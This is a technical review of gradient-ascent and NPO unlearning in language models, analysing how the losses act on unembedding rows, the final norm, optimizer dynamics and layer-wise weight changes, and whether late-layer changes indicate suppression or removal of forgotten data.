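# Late-layer and output-layer changes in gradient-ascent and NPO unlearning of language models

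## Unlearning losses and the path from hidden state to output token

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen a chosen part of its training data. For language models, the usual reasons are privacy, copyright and safety, because a model may recite someone's social security number, a passage from a novel, or advice that helps with a biological weapon. Training a new model without that data would solve this, but repeating it for every request is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers instead adjust the finished model's weights with a short round of further training. The forget set is the data to unlearn, and the retain set is the data on which the model's performance should be preserved.

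Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training on the forget set, and negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler successor. Both objectives lower the probability that the model assigns to forget-set text. A common claim is that they do so mostly by changing the network's final layers, so that the model stops outputting information it still encodes. Interpreting this claim requires knowing what those layers do.

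### From hidden state to token

Many unlearning experiments use TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. One answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Given this sentence up to "genre of", a model trained on it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and "Historical" should have the highest probability.

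The model is a transformer, a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B. Layers never overwrite this vector; they add to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic in full. In a simplified notation, layer $\ell$ computes

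$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer, $a_\ell$ the output of attention and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron; many authors write "feed-forward network"). Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head gives a weight to every earlier position and adds a transformed mixture of the vectors it finds there to the current one. This is how anything about the name "Carmen Montenegro" can reach the position where the genre has to come out.

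The MLP works on one position at a time, and its output is a weighted sum:

$$m_\ell = \sum_i c_i v_i, \qquad c_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as the MLP receives it, $k_i$ is a key vector, $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function, $c_i$ is the resulting coefficient and $v_i$ is a value vector. The keys and values are weights, which are the same for every input, while the coefficients are activations that the network computes for each token. Llama's MLP has three weight matrices instead of GPT-2's two, but the description still fits if the first two are treated together as the keys, as Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) do in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

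After the last layer, $L$, the vector passes through the final norm, which brings it to a standard size. In Llama models this means dividing by the root mean square of the entries and multiplying each entry by a learned gain. The unembedding matrix then holds one row $u_w$ for each token $w$. The dot product of that row with the normalised vector is the token's logit $z_w$, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

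$$z_w = u_w \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Historical" drops by 3 while the others stay the same, its odds fall by a factor of about 20, so a modest shift at this stage can change the answer.

Every layer only adds to the stream, so the final logit is a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLPs if we treat the norm's scaling factor as a constant. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) splits the MLP contributions further, into single value vectors. Adding $c_i v_i$ to the stream multiplies the unnormalised probability of token $w$ by $\exp(u_w \cdot c_i v_i)$, so a positive dot product promotes the token and a negative one demotes it. The direction of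 $v_i$ determines which tokens the value vector favours, and the coefficient $c_i$ determines how strongly it acts on each input. One value vector in GPT-2, for example, favours "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

The evidence does not fully support the common claim that value vectors store knowledge and coefficients retrieve it. When graduate students looked for common themes among the top 30 tokens of sampled GPT-2 value vectors, they could assign about 37% of the tokens to a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. Geva and colleagues think the task undercounts concepts, but most of the tokens fitted no theme that the annotators could name. A fact such as Montenegro's genre may well be spread across many value vectors, keys and attention heads.

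Training can lower the probability of "Historical" in several ways. It can rotate the token's unembedding row, alter the gains of the final norm, raise the logits of rival tokens, edit value vectors in the last MLPs, or change the keys there so that the coefficients on value vectors promoting the token shrink. It can also change an early layer, which alters the input to the late layers and shifts their coefficients even if their own weights stay the same. The phrase "the change happens late" is therefore ambiguous, because weights and activations can change in different layers.

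### The retrained model and TOFU

The standard target for unlearning is the retrained model, meaning the model that training would have produced without the forget set. *Position* (2026), a paper on overuse of the term "machine unlearning", defines unlearning by approximate indistinguishability from that model. Driving the probability of the forget-set answers to zero would not meet this criterion, because a retrained model can get some of them right by generalising from other data, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out. Unlearning in this sense should therefore remove only what training on the forget set added.

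A model can predict much of a forget-set answer without having trained on it. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, fed TOFU's forget-set answers token by token to a Llama-3.1-8B model that had never trained on them, and it still predicted 61% of the tokens correctly. Much of any answer is template wording or repeats the question. If an unlearned model assigns such text a lower probability than comparable text it has never seen, unlearning has gone too far, and the unusually low probability can reveal that the data was once in the training set.

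For a model trained on much of the web, nobody can produce a version retrained without the forgotten data to compare against. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by using fictional authors. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs. Fine-tuning raised the overlap between Llama's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98. The task is then to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and keep the rest. Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from fine-tuning, so "retraining" just means fine-tuning the base model again on the retain set. Every TOFU experiment can therefore compare three models: the original fine-tuned on all 200 authors, the unlearned one, and the retrained one.

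TOFU's forget quality score compares the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models. For each forget-set question, the truth ratio divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true answer, with a correction for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of whether the two models' truth ratios could come from the same distribution, and a value above 0.05 conventionally counts as meaningful forgetting. A second score, model utility, measures performance on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Neither score measures the network's internal states. A model may also store facts learned in five epochs of fine-tuning differently from facts learned during pretraining, so a layer-by-layer result on TOFU may not hold for pretrained knowledge.

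*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls the standard retraining paradigm limiting and in crucial respects ill-posed. If only outputs matter, unlearning succeeds even when the model retains a fact, as long as it never states it. But the retrained model is hard to replace for locating changes inside a network, because it shows what the hidden states look like when the information was never learned.

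### The three losses

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, brought gradient ascent to language models. Their aim was to honour deletion requests with a few parameter updates and no retraining, and the method is the ordinary training objective with its sign flipped. Written as a quantity to minimise, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

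where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for the answer to unlearn. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the forget set. Jang and colleagues applied it to whole 200-token passages, without a split into prompt and answer, in GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen.

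The gradient-ascent (GA) loss is the log-probability of the answer, which has no lower bound, so minimizing it keeps lowering that probability long after the answer has become improbable. The model soon writes gibberish on every subject, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls catastrophic collapse. On TOFU's 1% task, GA came closest to the retrained model at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply.

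Gradient difference (GradDiff), which Maini and colleagues took from earlier work by Liu and others, tries to hold the rest of the model in place by training normally on the retain set $D_r$ at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GradDiff}}(\theta) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The positive numbers $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the balance between the forget and retain terms, and TOFU sets both to 1. The retain term helps, but the forget term remains unbounded, and utility still fell substantially on the larger TOFU tasks.

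NPO changes the forget term itself. Zhang and colleagues started from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and dropped the preferred half. The forget-set answer plays the part of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

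In the NPO loss, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, frozen as a reference, and $\beta > 0$ controls how soon the gradient fades. The ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ starts at 1. As the ratio falls towards 0, the loss flattens out towards 0 and the gradient that lowers the answer's probability weakens. As $\beta$ approaches 0, this fading disappears and NPO becomes GA, up to a constant. For a simple logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO.

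NPO slows the drift but doesn't set a point where it should stop. In *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, Luong and Chen (2026) ran NPO on TOFU's 5% task at five learning rates. They measured how easily an attacker could recognise the forget set as training data, on a scale where the retrained model scores 0 and a model before unlearning scores about −100. NPO's scores ranged from −100, which means no forgetting, to +52, which is well past the target. A measurement of which layers changed therefore describes the model at only one point in this range, and a run that forgot too little may look quite different from one that went too far.

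In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a further weakness in NPO. It measures progress by distance from the original model, so it puts effort into unlearning answers that the original had barely memorized and too little into those it had memorized well. NPO's reported performance also varies considerably. In the original paper, which used Llama-2-7B-chat, NPO with a retain term was the only method to keep forget quality above 0.05 on TOFU's 10% task while largely preserving utility. Kim and colleagues, using Llama-3.1-8B, reported forget quality of 0.24 for NPO on the 5% task and 0.00 on the 10% task.

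All three losses remain standard baselines in 2026. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (November 2026) includes them among the eleven methods it runs. Its version of NPO has a retain term with the same weight as the forget term, as in much recent work, so "GA versus NPO" often compares a method without retain data to one with it. Its NPO runs also use a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, five times that of GA and GradDiff, which by itself could make the weights move further.

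### The claim and its four parts

None of these formulas contains a hidden state. The forget terms depend on the network only through the output probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so any internal change that lowers this probability improves the forget objective. This makes the late-layer claim plausible even without measurements. Hong and colleagues state the claim most clearly, arguing that fine-tuning methods of this family work mainly through the MLP coefficients of the final layers and leave the knowledge in the value vectors unchanged. Kim and colleagues write more generally that output-level methods can change what a model outputs "without removing what it knows".

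The claim combines four statements:

1. GA and NPO change the weights of the late layers more than those of the earlier ones.
2. The gradients of the two losses are largest in the late layers.
3. The activations of the late layers carry most of the change in the model's behaviour.
4. The earlier layers of the unlearned model still encode the forget-set information.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Large gradients need not produce large weight changes, because AdamW, the optimizer in most of these experiments, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Late coefficients can shift because early weights changed. If inserting the original model's late activations into the unlearned model restores an answer, those activations may have supplied the answer themselves, whether or not the unlearned model's earlier layers still encode it. Suppression means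 that the model still encodes information but keeps it out of the output, so it depends above all on the claim about the earlier layers, which measurements of weights or gradients cannot establish.

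## How the two losses act on the output layers

### The update to an unembedding row

Take one token of a forget-set answer, such as "Historical", and call it the target, $t$. GA lowers $\log p(t)$, whose derivative with respect to the logit of any token $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(t)}{\partial z_w} = \mathbf{1}[w=t] - p(w)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[w=t]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The logit is $z_w = u_w \cdot h$, with $h$ as shorthand for the final hidden state after the norm. One gradient step on the GA loss with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes row $w$ of the unembedding by

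$$\Delta u_w = \eta\,\big(p(w) - \mathbf{1}[w=t]\big)\,h$$

The target's row moves against $h$, and every other row moves towards $h$ in proportion to its token's probability.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 0 and 0, and the first is the target. Its probability is 0.787. If the squared norm of $h$ is 4 and the learning rate is 0.1, the row update alone changes the target's logit by $-0.1 \times 0.213 \times 4$, or about −0.085. Each of the other two logits rises by about 0.043, and the target's probability falls to 0.765. If the target's probability had already dropped to 0.01, its logit would change by about −0.40, almost five times as much.

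GA thus pushes weakly on tokens that the model is sure of and most strongly on tokens that it has already stopped predicting. *CE-U* (2025), which proposes a replacement for the GA loss, treats this as a defect. The difference is very large on memorised data. Fan and colleagues found that the original Llama-2-7B-chat gives TOFU's forget-set answers a length-normalised probability of about 0.99, so the factor $1-p(t)$ starts near 0.01 and can grow a hundredfold during unlearning.

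Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, object to the other half of the update, which raises the logits of rival tokens. They call this gradient spread and argue that in a large vocabulary GA mostly boosts other tokens. The formula only partly supports them. The pushes on the rivals' logits add up to $1-p(t)$, the size of the push on the target, and most of that total goes to the rivals that are already most likely. A rival that becomes more likely receives a larger push at the next step, so probability should concentrate on a few tokens rather than spread out.

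Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, measured such a pile-up. They gave unlearned versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and looked at the first token of the reply. After GA-type unlearning and after NPO, a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones, had very high logits, and the entropy of the distribution was far below the original model's. The models often chose option E when it read "I don't know", and about as often when an irrelevant sentence replaced it. The cause can't be located from output logits alone, because changed unembedding rows would produce this pattern, and so would an early-layer change that gives every prompt much the same final hidden state.

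### The final norm and the layers before it

Write $\rho$ for the root mean square of the entries of $h_L$, $\hat{x} = h_L/\rho$ for the rescaled vector, and $g$ for the learned gains, so that $h_i = g_i \hat{x}_i$. Let $\bar{u} = \sum_w p(w)\,u_w$ be the average unembedding row, weighted by probability. A GA step changes the $i$-th gain by

$$\Delta g_i = \eta\,\hat{x}_i\,(\bar{u}_i - u_{t,i})$$

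Positive gains shrink in the coordinates that favour the target over the average token and grow in those that favour the average token over the target.

Multiplying all the gains by a common factor slightly above 1 changes $\log p(t)$ in proportion to $z_t - \sum_w p(w) z_w$, the target's logit minus the average logit. In the three-token example this difference is 0.43. While it is positive, GA on balance shrinks the gains, which flattens the model's predictions. Once the target's logit falls below the average, GA enlarges the gains, which sharpens the predictions and further lowers the target's probability.

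Llama-2-7B has only 4,096 of these gains, and every prediction uses all of them. Different targets pull the same gain in different directions, so much of the gradient should cancel over a varied forget set. The remaining gradient would produce general changes, such as flattening or sharpening, which also affect retained text.

The layers before the norm receive their gradients through $h_L$. Differentiating $\log p(t)$ with respect to $h_L$ gives an error signal

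$$e_L = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(I - \frac{\hat{x}\hat{x}^{\top}}{d}\right)\big(g \odot (u_t - \bar{u})\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of entries, $I$ the identity matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The signal begins as the difference between the target's row and the average row. The norm then divides it by the size of the residual stream and strips out the part that would only lengthen or shorten $h_L$, since the norm cancels any such change.

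Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the signal travels backwards by the rule

$$e_{\ell-1} = e_\ell + J_\ell^{\top} e_\ell$$

in which the matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the attention and MLP outputs of layer $\ell$ respond to small changes in its input. The first term is an exact copy. If the $J$ terms were zero, layer 1 would receive the same error signal as layer 32. A value vector $v_i$ in layer $\ell$ gets the gradient $c_i e_\ell$ at each position, so its size depends on how active the vector is as well as on the signal.

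Late gradients can therefore be the largest, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. The $J$ terms may reinforce the copied signal or cancel part of it. Each layer also normalises its input, so $J_\ell$ includes a division by the size of the residual stream. The stream is usually smaller in early layers, so this factor can make early gradients larger than late ones. The unembedding and the final gains still have an advantage, because they act on the logits directly and no later layer can alter their effect.

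Under plain gradient descent, a small step lowers $\log p(t)$ by $\eta$ times the sum of all squared gradient entries. Each layer's share of that sum is its share of the decrease, so a layer with twice the gradient norm of another contributes four times as much. In this simplest setting, large gradients in the late layers would mean that most of the decrease comes from those layers, at least for one small step.

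### How NPO scales the same gradient

Zhang and colleagues showed that the NPO gradient for one answer is the GA gradient multiplied by a single number:

$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

At the start of unlearning, $r$ and $W$ both equal 1, so the first NPO step is exactly a GA step. Later, $W$ scales the answer's gradient equally in every layer. GA and NPO therefore have the same layer profile for a given answer and set of model weights. Where the change occurs can still differ between them because NPO weights the answers differently against one another, because the two runs reach different model weights, or because only one run includes a retain term.

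In the three-token example, the target's probability fell from 0.787 to 0.01, a ratio of about 0.0127. With $\beta = 1$, NPO multiplies the GA step by about 0.025, so the target's logit moves by −0.01 instead of −0.40. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is 0.785, so NPO still behaves much like GA even though the token has become improbable.

Because $r$ compares the probabilities of whole answers, modest drops in many token probabilities compound. If each of 20 tokens loses half its probability, $r$ is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

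| $\beta$ | $W$: one token, 0.787 to 0.01 | $W$: one token, probability halved | $W$: twenty tokens, each halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.785 | 0.965 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.67 | 0.000002 |

The damping also applies to the answer as a whole. If the probabilities of a few tokens collapse, $W$ shrinks for every token in the answer, so the answer can stop affecting the optimisation while the model still predicts part of it confidently.

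Measured weights follow this course. On TOFU's 5% task, Fan and colleagues found that $W$ varied widely between answers in the first epoch but mostly clustered around 1, so NPO began much like GA. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tracked the average weight for Llama-2-7B on the same task. It fell to almost 0 soon after the first epoch, and the loss and memorisation scores barely changed afterwards. They conclude that the weight acts as early stopping and may leave unlearning incomplete. On this evidence, most of an NPO run's effect comes from a short period when it is only beginning to differ from GA.

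Fan and colleagues propose SimNPO, which drops the reference model and divides the answer's log-probability by the number of tokens. The damping then depends on the average log-probability per token instead of the probability of the whole answer. In their TOFU test, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO, with almost the same model utility. SimNPO changes which answers receive gradient and when, but like NPO, it scales each answer's gradient by the same factor in every layer.

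### Growth without bound

Once the target is improbable, GA lowers its logit by nearly the same amount at every step. Under NPO, the step shrinks exponentially as the logit falls. If $h$ stays fixed in the three-token example, 100 GA steps on the rows take the target from 2 logits above each rival to about 54 below. The same number of NPO steps takes it to about 22 below with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 4 below with $\beta = 1$.

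Zhang and colleagues proved that drift from the original model is linear under GA and logarithmic under NPO. Their proof assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the examples' inputs are nearly orthogonal, so unlearning one barely affects another. They measured drift by the change in the model's scores on the forget examples. The theorem is about logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, so it covers how far the weights move but not where in a deep network they change.

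NPO's loss flattens out at 0 but reaches it only in the limit, so the logits can still drift indefinitely. Gu and colleagues argue in an appendix that NPO has the same unbounded growth as GA, which is wrong about the loss.

A result specifically about the final layer comes from Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*. They consider a plain MLP with $L$ layers under pure gradient ascent, without a retain term, and suppose that the loss goes to infinity. Since the loss can only become infinite if the gap between some rival's logit and the target's does, the logits must grow without bound. The logits are the final weight matrix times the activations of the layer before it, which leaves two cases:

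- If those activations stay bounded, the norm of the final weight matrix goes to infinity.
- If they don't, the gradient on the final matrix becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because it equals the activations times an error $p - e_t$ that doesn't vanish under ascent. Here $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $e_t$ has a 1 in the target's place and 0 elsewhere.

Under a second theorem, gradients also grow in earlier layers if activations are bounded, the error signal keeps a component along the direction the final matrix amplifies most, and the intermediate layers never entirely block the signal. The authors consider these conditions reasonable in practice. However, their proof requires the intermediate layers to pass on at least a fixed positive fraction of the signal throughout training, which is stronger than the stated condition that the fraction is positive at each step.

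Neither theorem covers a transformer directly, since the network they analyze has no residual stream, attention or final norm. But adding the norm makes the first result more specific. The rescaled vector $\hat{x}$ always has length $\sqrt{d}$, however large the residual stream becomes, so the logits can grow without bound only if the unembedding rows or the final gains do. Unlimited ascent on a Llama model with all weights trainable would therefore eventually have to change these last weights.

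Real runs stop long before the weights approach infinity. On TOFU's 10% task, Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 question-and-answer pairs for 10 epochs in batches of 32, or about 125 steps. Their learning rate was $10^{-5}$, so a weight that moved by the full learning rate at every step would have changed by little more than 0.001. If the entries of $h$ have a size of about 1, shifting all 4,096 entries of a row by 0.001 in the right directions changes its logit by about 4, which can be enough to change an answer. GA can therefore wreck a model's predictions while the weights are still far from infinite, and the theorem doesn't show that this early damage is in the final layer.

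Gradient ascent also does not inherently grow without limit or concentrate in late layers. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies a trained classifier whose weights are, up to a small error, a weighted sum with one gradient term per training example. A single ascent step on the first-layer weights removes an example's contribution by cancelling its term, provided the step size matches the example's coefficient in that sum. The result gives no way to find the matching step size for a language model.

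### From gradient to weight change

The formulas so far describe plain gradient descent, but most of these experiments use AdamW. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether the gradient is 1 or 0.001. If late layers have gradients 100 times larger than early ones, their weights won't move 100 times as far.

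This also changes the row update. Under plain gradient descent, the row of a rival token with a probability of one in a million hardly moves. In the first AdamW step, it moves about as far as the target's row, as long as its gradient is well above the tiny constant that AdamW adds to the denominator. The rows of many tokens unrelated to the forget set should therefore change. These changes affect the output less than their total size suggests, because adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding leaves all probabilities unchanged.

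AdamW also changes each layer's share of the immediate effect. If every weight moves by about $\eta$ in the direction that lowers $\log p(t)$, a layer contributes $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradients, not the sum of their squares, so large matrices with many small gradients count for more. Many measurements compare gradient norms across layers, which can lead to wrong estimates of how much each layer matters under AdamW.

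AdamW does not cancel NPO's damping in a short run. Zhang and colleagues remark that the optimizer is scale-invariant, so changing the weights of the loss terms does not alter the effective learning rate. A constant factor on the whole gradient would drop out, but $W$ falls during the run. At default settings, AdamW's average of squared gradients reaches back about a thousand steps, so in a run of 125 steps the large early gradients stay in the denominator until the end, and the later NPO steps shrink. GA's gradients start small and grow, so its steps can temporarily exceed the learning rate. When there is a retain term, the fall in $W$ also makes the retain gradient a growing part of each NPO update.

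Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of training the full weights. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. Researchers usually attach these adapters to the attention and MLP matrices and leave the norms and the unembedding frozen. The updates $\Delta u_w$ and $\Delta g_i$ are then never applied, and GA can lower the target's logit only by changing $h$. The unembedding of such a model stays unchanged because it was frozen, not because of how GA works.

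Freezing these parts also gives the GA loss a lower bound, because fixed rows, fixed gains and a rescaled vector of fixed length keep every logit within a finite range. This bound may be far too low to protect the model. When Garg and colleagues ran GradDiff with LoRA on Phi-1.5 for 1,000 steps of TOFU's 10% task, the gradient norm in the MLPs rose to about $10^5$. Bounding the adapters' weights with a sine function kept the norm between about 10 and 100. It also raised forget quality from practically 0 to 0.94 and model utility from 0.28 to 0.52.

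The paper presents this as confirmation of its theory. But if the unembedding and final norm were frozen, the logits could not have gone to infinity, and the theorem's premise did not hold. The experiment shows that MLP adapters can become unstable, and the paper reports that they are less stable than attention adapters, but the experiment doesn't isolate the last layer.

LoRA can also unlearn too little. When Cha and colleagues applied GradDiff with ordinary LoRA to GPT-Neo-125M, it did not sufficiently unlearn 32 text sequences within 20 epochs. More epochs or a higher learning rate achieved the unlearning but damaged the model's reasoning and dialogue. LoRA and full fine-tuning runs with the same loss can thus differ in how much they unlearn as well as in which weights they can change, so a comparison of their layers should first match them on the amount of forgetting.

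In models with tied embeddings, one matrix serves as both the unembedding and the table of input token vectors. GPT-2 and the small Llama 3.2 text models work this way, while Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B keep two matrices. In a tied model, changing the output row for "Historical" also changes the vector that enters the first layer whenever that token appears in a prompt. The row receives a second gradient from its use as an input. Freezing the output layer of such a model also freezes its input embeddings.

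## How much the weights of each layer change

Comparing a model's weights before and after unlearning is the most direct test of whether GA and NPO change late layers more than early ones. It needs two saved copies of the model and no new data. But researchers measure the size of a change in several ways, and these measures can rank the same layers differently.

### Four measures of change

Let $W$ be a weight matrix with $n$ entries, $W'$ the same matrix after unlearning, and $\Delta W = W' - W$. The absolute change is the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

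$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{ij} \Delta W_{ij}^2}$$

Dividing this norm by $\|W\|_F$ gives the relative change, and dividing it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the typical change per parameter. Cosine similarity treats the two matrices as long vectors and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(W, W') = \frac{\sum_{ij} W_{ij} W'_{ij}}{\|W\|_F \, \|W'\|_F}$$

The table below applies all four to matrices with the shapes found in Llama-2-7B. The typical weights and changes are invented for illustration.

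| Module | Number of weights | Typical weight | Change per parameter | Absolute change | Relative change | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early query matrix | 16.8 million | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 4.1 | 10% | 0.9950 |
| Late query matrix | 16.8 million | 0.03 | 0.0015 | 6.1 | 5% | 0.9988 |
| Unembedding | 131 million | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 9.2 | 4% | 0.9992 |
| Final norm gains | 4,096 | 1 | 0.0020 | 0.13 | 0.2% | 0.999998 |

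The unembedding has the largest absolute change because it has the most weights. The early query matrix has the largest relative change because its weights started small, and the norm gains have the largest change per parameter. The late query matrix changed more than the early one in absolute terms but less in relative terms, so the two measures could support different conclusions about where unlearning happens.

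The cosines in the table are calculated on the assumption that the changes are uncorrelated with the original weights. The cosine is then $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, where $r$ is the relative change, so a cosine of 0.999 corresponds to a relative change of about 4.5%. Values very close to 1 are therefore normal after a short training run. Cosine similarity also ignores scaling, so halving every weight in a matrix leaves the cosine at 1.

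None of the four measures accounts for the inputs a matrix receives. If a matrix has 4,096 input dimensions, a change aligned with one particular input can alter the output for that input 64 times as much as a random change of the same Frobenius norm. Gradient updates are partly aligned with inputs because they consist of products of error signals and actual inputs. A small, aligned change in one layer can therefore have a larger effect than a large, scattered change in another.

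AdamW moves each weight by about the learning rate at each step, whatever the gradient's size, so a weight's total change depends on how consistent its gradients are. After 125 steps, a weight is about 125 learning rates from its start if its gradient always has the same sign, but only about 11 if the sign varies at random, because most of the steps cancel. A larger change in late layers may therefore mean that their gradients agree more from batch to batch, even if the gradients are no larger.

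### Layer profiles

The closest measurement for NPO comes from *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a rival method, REPO, for removing toxic behaviour. It plots the relative distance between the original and unlearned weights for each transformer block (one layer's attention and MLP together). NPO, REPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) all tended to change later blocks more than earlier ones. REPO's changes were much larger, particularly from the middle of the network to the end, while those of NPO and DPO were more spread out. The paper attributes this to the losses, because REPO's acts directly on the hidden states of the final block, whereas those of NPO and DPO act on output probabilities.

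This supports the view that NPO changes later layers somewhat more than earlier ones. DPO shows the same pattern, which suggests that it isn't specific to unlearning losses. The comparison covers only whole blocks, so it can't separate attention from MLPs, and it excludes the unembedding and final norm. A relative measure would also rise with depth if later layers started with smaller weights and every weight moved by the same amount.

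For a loss that includes GA, the clearest profile is from models that take images as well as text. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, unlearned harmful content in LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP-7B and IDEFICS-9B. They put LoRA adapters on the attention projections of the language model and kept the 4-bit base weights frozen, a set-up known as QLoRA. Training ran for 1,000 AdamW steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The loss combined three terms:

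- gradient ascent on harmful answers, with a weight of 0.5
- ordinary training towards a fixed refusal, with a weight of 1
- a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on harmless data, also with a weight of 1

For each layer, Balaji and colleagues added up the Frobenius norms of the changes made by its adapters. In all three systems, the totals were disproportionately large in layers 24 to 31, the last quarter of the language model, whether the forget set contained only text or images with text. The layer profiles for the two kinds of forget set correlated at 0.55 in LLaVA and 0.71 in IDEFICS. Balaji and colleagues call the profiles strikingly similar, although a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation between layers unexplained.

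Matrix size is unlikely to explain this result, because the attention projections are the same size in every layer. The loss is a bigger problem, because its refusal term has twice the weight of its GA term, and training a model to begin its answers with a stock refusal could itself change late layers most. Without a run that uses only GA or only the refusal term, we can't tell which term produced the profile. Because the MLPs, norms and unembedding were frozen, the experiment also doesn't show how GA would divide its changes between those parts and attention.

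Another late-heavy profile appears in Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Their starting point, task arithmetic, unlearns by subtraction. It fine-tunes a copy of the pretrained model on the forget set alone, takes the difference between the two sets of weights, and subtracts that difference from the model trained on everything:

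$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{full}} - (\theta_{\text{forget-only}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}})$$

Cai and colleagues plotted this difference for the query, key and value matrices in six of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: the first two, two in the middle and the last two. They used the forget set from TOFU's 1% task, and report that the changes induced by unlearning grew with depth.

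The difference, however, comes from ordinary training on the forget set, not from GA or NPO, and the subtraction only reverses its sign. Cai and colleagues also ran GA, GradDiff and NPO as competing methods, but the plots show only the task-arithmetic difference.

The result is more useful as a baseline. If learning about two invented authors changes the deep attention layers most, completely undoing that learning should also change them most. Changes concentrated in the late layers after GA or NPO would then be compatible with both removal and suppression. To count as a sign of suppression, they would at least have to be more concentrated there than the changes from ordinary training on the same text, and none of these experiments makes that comparison.

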